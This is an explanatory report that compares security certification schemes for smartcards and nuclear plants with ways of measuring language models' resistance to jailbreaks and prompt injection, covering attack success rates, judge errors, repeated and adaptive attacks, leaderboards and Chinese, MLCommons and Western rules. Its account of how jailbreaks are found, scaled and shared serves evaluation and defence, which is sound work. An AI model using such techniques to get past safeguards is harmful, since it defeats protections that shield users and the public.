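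Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, rates attacks on a smartcard, such as a bank card with a chip, by their "attack potential". This rating combines factors such as time, expertise and equipment. Time alone would be a poor measure of resistance, because one attack might take a student a month with cheap equipment, while another might take an expert a day with a very expensive microscope.

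*CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, rates an attack on five factors: the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product's design, their opportunity to access the product, and their equipment. Evaluators give points for each factor, and the total places the attack in a band from basic to beyond high. A maker chooses the level of attacker its product should resist, and the product fails if the evaluator finds an attack within that attacker's reach.

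The EU runs its own Common Criteria scheme, EUCC. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the attack potential scale to smartcards. Evaluators score each attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card. For the second score, they assume that a different attacker has the first attacker's complete written instructions. ENISA admits that this is a worst case, since rival criminal gangs may not share their discoveries.

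An invented attack might score as follows.

| Factor | Discovering the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Between a week and a month | 6 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive | 4 | Public | 0 |
| Cards needed | 10 to 29 | 1 | 10 to 29 | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | | 14 |

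"Sensitive" knowledge is available only to particular teams at the maker. The second attacker gets no points for this knowledge because the instructions already contain whatever the first attacker learned. "Specialised" equipment generally costs between €10,000 and €200,000.

The total is 32. European smartcard evaluators have long required at least 31 points for resistance to a "high" attack potential, so the card passes on this attack. It must also reach 31 on every other attack the evaluator finds, and a single attack that scores 24 would disqualify it.

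The total doesn't measure how likely an attack is. According to the manual, an attacker's motivation is difficult to turn into a probability except at the extremes. Certification at a lower level also provides little evidence about better-equipped attackers. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification body, notes that an evaluation at the basic level wouldn't consider attacks requiring moderate or higher potential. Evaluators need to report remaining weaknesses only in the band directly above the level tested.

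### How much depends on the evaluator

An evaluator can't score an attack that nobody in the laboratory thinks of. The Common Criteria manual says that finding weaknesses during other work depends on the evaluators' experience and knowledge and is "not reproducible in approach", but it requires evaluators to document their tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. A second laboratory should therefore be able to reproduce an attack that the first one found, but may not have found it independently. Repeating a known attack fits Peck's definition of an objective test much better than searching for one does.

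Evaluators also have little time to search for attacks. ENISA expects testing of a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months, while real attackers may have years. If evaluators estimate that an attack would take more than four months, they can award extra points for time without spending that long on it, but only if measurements or other analysis support the estimate. They also often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of repeating it in full.

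Laboratories sometimes test special samples with some protections switched off, which lets them find weak spots faster. They then calculate two scores. The first estimates the effort an attacker would need without such samples. The second uses the laboratory's actual effort, plus points for how closely the maker guards the samples. The lower score normally counts. Evaluators must also rate the difficulty for someone outside the laboratory, because their own staff may have practised similar attacks for years.

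According to the manual, its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The adjustment for time can be large. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, the general scale gives up to 19 points for time. The smartcard scale gives at most 6 for time spent discovering an attack and 10 for time spent repeating it. If the maker disputes a score and the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

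Peck refused to let an official's judgement decide whether a car complied. Judgement does less harm in card certification, because the maker applies voluntarily and the arguments take place before the certificate is issued. Even so, two honest laboratories could score the same card differently.

### When an attack becomes well known

Evaluators initially give a new attack points for the time and expertise its inventors needed to develop it. The certification body later sets a date after which evaluators count only the effort of applying the known technique to the product under test, and the EU scheme harmonises that decision.

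Suppose the invented attack becomes well known and a proficient person can adapt it to the card in a few days. The discovery points for time and expertise each fall from 5 to 2. This lowers the total from 32 to 26, so the card no longer reaches 31 even though it has not changed.

The threshold can therefore stay the same while the protection a new card needs keeps rising. ENISA also plans to update its equipment tables as prices fall and new tools appear. The FDA's annual influenza panel responds to change too, but manufacturers only have to publish the results.

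A certificate reflects the attacks evaluators knew about when it was issued. EUCC certificates normally last no more than five years, so the maker eventually has to deal with the newer scores. Until then, a bank that issued the cards may carry much of the risk. ENISA published the February 2025 version of the scoring document before the European Commission had formally adopted it, and warned readers that it was not yet binding.

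The scale suits a card held in an attacker's hand better than a device connected to the internet. GlobalPlatform says that remote attacks matter much more for connected devices, that makers often patch these devices regularly, and that attacks which can be repeated across many devices are catastrophic. It adds that the existing approach doesn't really consider attacks made up of several parts. Language models have all of these problems, and patches help only if the evaluator's result still applies to the patched version.

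### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in law the attackers that a nuclear plant's security must be able to defeat, and calls this description the "design basis threat". The NRC requires plants to be able to defeat these attackers with "high assurance", another phrase without a number.

According to the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the attackers are well trained, dedicated and willing to die. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an insider. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, and for cyber attacks. The public text, current in July 2026, doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. The NRC keeps such details secret because attackers could use a published figure to decide how large a force to bring.

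Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the attacker is realistic. A plant's operators know the details and can plan for them, so they do not have the problem that carmakers had with the J963 dummy. By contrast, any parent can look up the CPSC test's limit on how many children may open a bottle.

The NRC adopted the first version in 1977 and has revised it mainly after real attacks. In 1994 it added vehicles and vehicle bombs, following an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the World Trade Center bombing in 1993. After the September 2001 attacks, it tightened security through unpublished orders, and in 2007 it issued a public rule.

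Since 2005, federal law has also required the NRC to hold mock attacks at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A team with the abilities described in the design basis threat tries to reach vital equipment, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use simulated weapons. As with safes, the result depends partly on how good the attackers are. The guards also know an exercise is coming, because live weapons have to be put away first.

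A few exercises can reveal a bad plan but can't measure a success rate. A plant whose defenses would fail against half of all mock attacks still has a one-in-eight chance of stopping three in a row. The packaging test requires at least 50 children before a package can pass or fail, and a plant can't stage 50 mock attacks.

### *Public Citizen v. NRC*

The 2007 rule left out attacks from the air, although the September 2001 attackers had used airliners. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, had already sued the NRC for changing the threat without a public rulemaking. That case ended when the NRC agreed to hold one. The two groups then challenged the resulting rule, and New York State joined them.

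Judges Hall and Thomas disagreed in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Hall wrote the Ninth Circuit's majority opinion, which upheld the NRC's rule. The rule covered only attackers whom a private security force could "reasonably be expected" to defeat. Hall accepted that an aircraft was more like a missile than a truck. Guards can fight people who drive up to a plant, but only anti-aircraft weapons can actively stop a plane, and private guards don't have them.

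The NRC had taken a similar position in the 1960s, when it declined to require plants near Cuba to have defenses against missiles. Courts had accepted that defending against a foreign enemy was the government's job. In the 2007 rule, the NRC relied on other federal agencies to prevent most air attacks, and on measures at the plants to limit the damage from any that succeeded. Hall thought that was enough, because the law requires "adequate protection" and permits some risk.

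The challengers also objected that the NRC had relied on secret information, but Hall held that the Atomic Energy Act allowed it. An earlier court had let the agency define adequate protection case by case, without "a mechanical verbal formula or set of objective standards". The NRC had left its "reasonable expectation" test vague to preserve its flexibility. Congress gave NHTSA no such freedom over car safety, so courts would probably reject a vehicle standard that relied on the same secrecy and flexibility.

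Thomas agreed that the NRC could divide responsibility between private guards and the government and keep security information secret. But he thought leaving out air attacks was arbitrary. The NRC cited its own engineering studies to show that a release of radiation was unlikely, but the studies available in the record found that some plants might not withstand being hit by a large aircraft.

Thomas's objection is hard to answer from the public record. The NRC's limit depends on what private guards can do, but an attack doesn't become less dangerous because they can't stop it. Leaving the greater threat to the government is reasonable only if the government can deal with it, and the main evidence for that was secret. Earlier in 2009, the NRC had partly addressed the concern with a separate rule that requires applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs would withstand the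 impact of a large airliner.

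## Measuring a language model's resistance to attack

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. According to The Decoder, it took six hours to develop. At the end of June, the safety research group FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5, some of them with hacking requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* that none of the 1,500 worked reliably.

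Both results may be right, because OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute's test, the two groups used different requests, and FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance while the institute's experts could adjust theirs. A claim that a model resists attack, or an attack success rate of 2 percent, means little unless the tester also reports conditions like these.

### What the rate counts

A tester must choose which requests count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about politics, might break it for seven and would clearly be fine for two. The models in the earlier study answered between 31 and 52 percent of the 160 requests without a jailbreak, partly because there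 was often no good reason to refuse.

FAR.AI tried to avoid this problem by having two outside experts rate each of 180 technical requests, though the experts still disagreed about some requests on chemistry and explosives. It added another 180 requests that were less technical and more openly malicious. The subject of the requests also affects the result. The AI Security Institute has often found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological weapons, the subject on which developers place the heaviest safeguards.

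The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate more than the method of attack does. In one published comparison on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, one method succeeded on 89 percent of requests with 392 attempts at each, while another succeeded on 31 percent with one attempt at each. A method with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

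Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They gave a smaller version of Llama 2 each of the 160 requests 50 times, without any jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same model, although with a different judge.

Testers also choose which safeguards the attacker faces. OpenAI runs its published jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the commercial product, so the results measure how well one layer works. When a developer releases the model itself, known as an open-weight model, people who download it can switch off any separate filters and cheaply undo its training to refuse.

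A test result applies only to the version of the model and safeguards that was tested. Ten of FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks reliably got help with biological weapons from SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, but none did so from its successor, Grok 4.5. In most other subjects, Grok 4.5 did no better or did worse. Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI made several fixes after the AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. After the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, the institute could not check OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem in the version it was given to test.

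### Errors by the judge

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually judges whether each attack succeeded. The judge can wrongly count a harmless answer as a success for the attacker (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). On average:

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes caught + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

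Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time about each. The measured rates are 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of real successes against the first model and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless answers, but catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent for the second.

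*Escaping Alignment* (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters, using 12 million answers from a small open-weight model to 400 requests. One judge counted 4.4 percent of the answers as jailbreaks, and another counted 0.3 percent. Both judges counted the same answer as a jailbreak in only 0.12 percent of cases. On the 20 hardest requests, the first judge wrongly counted about 1.4 percent of the answers as jailbreaks, and these errors made up nearly all the successes it recorded.

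A judge with that error rate can make a safe model look unsafe. If a tester collects 300 harmless answers to one request, and the judge has a 1.4 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the tester has a more than 98 percent chance of recording at least one successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attack methods that generate many candidates can accumulate false positives instead of real jailbreaks.

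FAR.AI's judge mostly made the opposite mistake. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that the judge missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failed ones. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak "universal" if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in a subject. If the same error rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98 percent to reach the threshold. FAR.AI therefore probably missed some universal jailbreaks.

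Even a perfect judge of compliance would not measure how dangerous an answer is, because a model can comply with a request for weapon-making instructions and give ones that don't work. FAR.AI checks that answers are specific and relevant but not that they are accurate. The AI Security Institute reports that answers obtained with its own universal jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

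### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

A model that resists 99.9 percent of attempts will probably fail against someone who can make 1,000 of them. To keep that person's chance of success below 1 percent, the chance per attempt would have to be about 1 in 100,000. A tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to show this with 95 percent confidence. *Escaping Alignment* used 40 times as many answers, so a test of this size is practical with software, unlike the 3 billion flight hours needed to test the aviation target. But the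 result would apply only to attempts like those the tester made.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to add 0.01 percentage points to the next attempt's chance. The chance of success within 100 attempts is then about 45 percent, compared with about 10 percent if the attacker learned nothing. A tester who measured only first attempts would miss this increase.

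Independence can also fail because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with a new model in September, gives an example involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios against Astra and 27.0 percent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

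Two different models could score 8.5 percent on that test. One might fail on the first attempt in 8.5 percent of scenarios and never fail in the rest, so its score would still be 8.5 percent after 150 attempts. Another might have a 0.6 percent chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, so its score would rise to about 59 percent after 150 attempts. OpenAI reports results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which helps distinguish these cases.

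For jailbreaks, OpenAI also measures how often Astra resists every attempt by automated attackers as the number of attempts grows. A single unsafe answer counts as a failure, so this measure is much stricter than an average over all attempts. On OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, the average share of attempts resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. Despite this large improvement, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts at the new rate would still have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

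Repeated attempts also give the developer information about the user. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high risk, so the thousandth attempt from one account may be less likely to succeed than the first. A test that sends every attempt to an unchanging model does not measure this protection.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static benchmark is a fixed list of attacks. It takes few resources to run and applies the same attacks to every model. However, developers can train their models to resist the listed attacks without making them much better at resisting others. In an adaptive test, the attacker can change the attacks in response to the defence.

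Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. One that had allowed 2 percent of attacks on a static benchmark allowed 96 percent in the new test. Another, which relied partly on a hidden check, failed 76 percent of the time against attackers who didn't know about the check and 95 percent against attackers who knew how it worked.

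Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded.

These results show that a low score on a static benchmark is weak evidence of security, but not that attackers will defeat 90 percent of commercial safeguards. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They also mostly tested research methods one at a time, whereas the leading developers combine several layers of defence.

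Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested three of the same defences on a small open-weight model and found adaptive success rates of up to 50 percent. Nasr and colleagues had measured between 71 and 96 percent for those three, using different attackers and models. The 2026 paper also compared static and adaptive attacks, but it used 420 cases for the static test and a subset of 40 vulnerable ones for the adaptive test, so some of the increase in success rate from static to adaptive must come from the choice of cases.

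Some defences survive adaptive attack, at least on easier tasks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets, learning from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate filter on the model's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can presumably search for the exact secrets, whereas a filter for weapons instructions has to recognise dangerous advice in any wording.

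FAR.AI's leaderboard is a very large, mainly static test. FAR.AI started with 67 known techniques, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. It left out methods that adjust to the model's answers because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The table shows how many combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject in July 2026. The cost for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

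| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert knew which techniques tended to work and used only those, so more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations succeeded against Grok, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. For the models where 1,000 random combinations included no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.4 percent of all combinations, or around 400,000 attacks, could still be universal. The $14,000 figure is therefore a statistical lower bound, and FAR.AI has not shown that anyone could break those models for that price.

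### How much harder attacks have become

Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to break the safeguards. The AI Security Institute records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. Still, it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

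Developers' own figures also show improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. The fixed jailbreak set in Astra's system card, for example, consists of attacks that OpenAI's software generated to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is stronger evidence.

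Developers now search for jailbreaks on a scale that few attackers could match. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one processor for about 80 years. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, in which a filter may catch what the model fails to refuse.

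The leaderboard shows that the improvement is uneven. The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters more. An attacker who fails against one company's model can try another's.

### What hours and dollars leave out

A measure of effort is easier to interpret than a success rate, because testers can compare it with the effort an attacker is likely to make. But the time to a first success varies widely by chance. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any given minute, and needs 7 hours on average. The search will take less than 45 minutes one time in ten, and more than 16 hours one time in ten. If a tester runs a single search and it takes 7 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is about 2 to 280 hours.

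The result also depends on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which someone starting from nothing would have to build. A measurement in hours of expert time can also leave out a large amount of computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's team using a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts until a model complied. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a time measured before such tools existed may overstate how long an attacker who has them would need.

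The greatest difficulty is that people can share a jailbreak. Suppose one expert spends 7 hours finding one and posts it online, and 999 other people each need 10 minutes to copy and use it. The average effort is then a little over 10 minutes per person. The 7 hours still measures how hard the jailbreak was to find, but it indicates little about how well the safeguards protect against everyone who uses it afterwards.

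The institute's 40-fold increase arose partly because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. If someone had already published a jailbreak for the second system, the expert might have needed only minutes to break it too. Smartcard evaluators give separate scores for finding an attack and repeating it, but published jailbreak tests generally report only the time or cost of finding one.

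A developer can limit the damage from a jailbreak by fixing the weakness it exploits. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, changes its safeguards and tests them again. FAR.AI expected exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch them, so it built new attacks from the same ideas. A jailbreak that took 7 hours to find is much less useful if it stops working the next day than if it works for six months. To measure this, testers would have to record how long each jailbreak lasts and how much work it takes to adapt after a fix. The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a shared jailbreak can keep working on them indefinitely.

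## Numeric limits already written for language models

In China, when a developer tests a chatbot on a sample of risky questions, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of content that the government considers unsafe. The test does not have to include jailbreaks. A benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons includes them, but it is voluntary. The main European and American AI laws require developers to manage the risk of jailbreaks but set no limit on how often one may succeed.

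### China's three pass marks

The Chinese figures come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), kept the pass marks and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the standard.

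| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent acceptable in each sample |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Does it answer what it should? | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

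An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers from specialised services such as medical chatbots.

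None of the 31 types mentions instructions for weapons, although an answer containing them would presumably count as endangering national security or as content prohibited by law. The 2024 document contained a warning for developers to watch for models that could help people write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for this, and the national standard omits the warning.

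The third test stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything, much as the adult test stops a manufacturer from passing with a child-resistant bottle that adults can't open either. Its questions must cover subjects that a cautious Chinese developer might prefer to avoid, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

The developer is supposed to update the banks at least once a month. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discriminatory risk and 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870.

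### One model through the Chinese test

Suppose human judges accept 930 of the 1,000 answers a developer samples from its model, and software accepts 912 of another 1,000. The model refuses 288 (96 percent) of the 300 questions it should refuse and 12 (4 percent) of the 300 it should answer. It passes all three tests, although the human judges found 70 answers unacceptable.

The samples are large enough for most purposes. If each sampled question is an independent trial, a model with a true rate of 92 percent would pass the human-judged test about 99 times in 100, and one with a true rate of 88 percent would pass about 3 times in 100. The rule has no confidence bound like the one for influenza tests, but the sample of 1,000 questions makes one largely unnecessary.

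A bigger weakness is that the pass marks apply to all the risks together. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to every question about promoting terrorism and a good answer to everything else. If the main bank has 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 on that subject, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and the model will score about 97.5 percent. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each political or discriminatory risk, so a sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would include about 12 on terrorism. The model would score about 96 percent and probably pass that test too. The influenza rule prevents this by applying its minimum to each virus separately.

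The developer also writes the test questions. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't exclude those questions from the final assessment. A high score may therefore show mainly that the model has learned to answer the developer's own questions.

### Plain questions and persistent attackers

Neither Chinese document requires the banks to contain jailbreaks. The model has to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to produce illegal content, whereas a jailbreak usually disguises what the user wants. A developer could add jailbreaks, but they would probably lower the model's score. Neither document specifies how many times the tester should try each question.

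The national standard covers attacks in a separate clause, which requires developers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. An assessor checks this by reading the developer's plans for detecting attacks and looking at its logs, which does not require anyone to attack the model.

The test may also understate how well a finished service is protected. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before further processing, so a filter that removes bad answers afterwards would apparently not affect the result.

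The 2024 document set one numeric limit for persistent users. If someone entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day, the developer had to take measures such as suspending that user's service. Someone who wanted to make 1,000 attempts, and lost an account after every five, would need 200 accounts. The limit works only if the system recognises the attempts as harmful, which a good jailbreak prevents. The national standard dropped both figures and lets each developer choose and announce its own.

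### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T means that a standard is recommended, and a commercial listing, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classifies this one that way. Its figures matter because of a separate regulation, China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI. Article 17 requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the 2024 document as a clear standard for that assessment. According to its own text, the newer standard supports filing, testing and evaluation.

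Only the 90 percent figure is in the main text of the national standard. The bank sizes, monthly updates, sample sizes and both refusal limits are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The 2024 document worded the pass marks as requirements, but it worded the bank sizes and monthly updates as recommendations that could not change the overall conclusion.

Under the 2024 document, the developer could assess itself or hire someone else. For an in-house assessment, TC260 required the signatures of the company's legal representative and of the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance. If a requirement wasn't met, the developer could explain that another measure achieved the same effect, or describe how it planned to comply later, and the report would conclude that the requirements were "partially met". The document didn't specify whether the authorities would accept that conclusion.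 The national standard rates each item as compliant or non-compliant and omits the rules on who assesses and who signs.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was testing companies' models itself with batches of questions, rather than relying only on developers' reports. The system is therefore closer to approval before sale than to self-certification, and a developer that meets every published figure may still fail the regulator's own test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, wrote in its introduction that the stricter measures might be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

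### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons brings together technology companies and researchers to write shared tests. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, presented a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5. The text version works like this:

1. The tester gives the model 1,200 plain prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons.
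2. Another language model labels each answer as violating or not violating the safety rules.
3. Software rewrites every prompt with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or an unusual encoding.
4. The tester gives the model the rewritten prompts, and the same judge labels the answers.
5. The difference between the two shares of safe answers is the "resilience gap".

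The average share of safe answers across 39 models fell from about 80 percent on plain prompts to 60 percent under attack. Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade under attack.

The grades depend on a reference system. MLCommons calls a model "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference violates the rules 10 percent of the time, a model that violates them 14 percent of the time is Good. If MLCommons later switched to a reference that violates them 4 percent of the time, the same model would be Poor. This lets the standard rise with the technology, as it does in some European HIV test rules, but a developer can't know next year's pass mark. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, of 0.1 percent.

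The judge is too inaccurate for that limit to mean much yet. On 921 test items, it missed 17.1 percent of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of safe ones. At those error rates, a model that never broke the rules would still show a violation rate of 29.7 percent, and one that broke them in 10 percent of its answers would show a rate of 35 percent.

The judge's error rates can't have been the same on plain prompts as on attacks, because it recorded violations on only about 20 percent of plain prompts for the average model, which is below that floor. Goel and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on prompts rewritten as attacks. It probably raises fewer false alarms on plain prompts, and if so, part of the 20-point resilience gap comes from the judge rather than the models. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that the judge was less accurate than they would accept for a full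 release, but they considered it stable enough for broad grades.

The grade also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Two tactics lowered scores a lot and one had almost no effect, but the benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, so adding weak attacks makes a model look more resistant. Goel and colleagues warned that the grade does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

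MLCommons had planned a full version of the benchmark for early 2026. That February, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explained in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* why MLCommons was withholding comparative scores. Nobody had measured the judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks, so a poor score might reflect the judge's errors, and a published ranking could mislead. For the later version they wanted results that different organisations could reproduce, attack software that outsiders could audit, a defensible method for choosing attacks, and the judge's error rates for each attack family. The benchmark still excluded conversations with several turns, attacks in other languages and instructions hidden in web pages. MLCommons still labelled it a draft in June 2026.

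The benchmark is voluntary. Goel and colleagues suggest that a company set its own maximum resilience gap for each hazard before releasing a model, as part of its ordinary risk management. The company could also decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit.

Two other industry measures appeared in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives models higher scores for refusing harmful requests, including under common attacks, while still answering harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A regulator might use such a scale to decide how quickly a developer must fix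 a jailbreak, without limiting how many a model may have.

### What European and American laws require instead

The many numbers in the main Western laws mostly determine which companies each law covers, how fast they must report an incident and how large a fine can be.

| Law | What it requires on robustness | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems | No minimum level |
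| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Adversarial testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | A presumption that the rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 10^26 training operations, $500 million in revenue, 15 days to report most incidents, fines up to $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | $500 million in revenue, 72 hours to report, fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
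| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Developers must protect these systems against people who try to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. They must also state each system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act sets no minimum for accuracy or robustness.

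European standards bodies could fill that gap with the harmonised standards they are writing. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission cited late standards as one reason for proposing to delay the high-risk rules, which now start to apply in December 2027 and August 2028. A numeric limit in those standards might still do little about chatbots that help with weapons, because the Act covers general-purpose models under separate rules.

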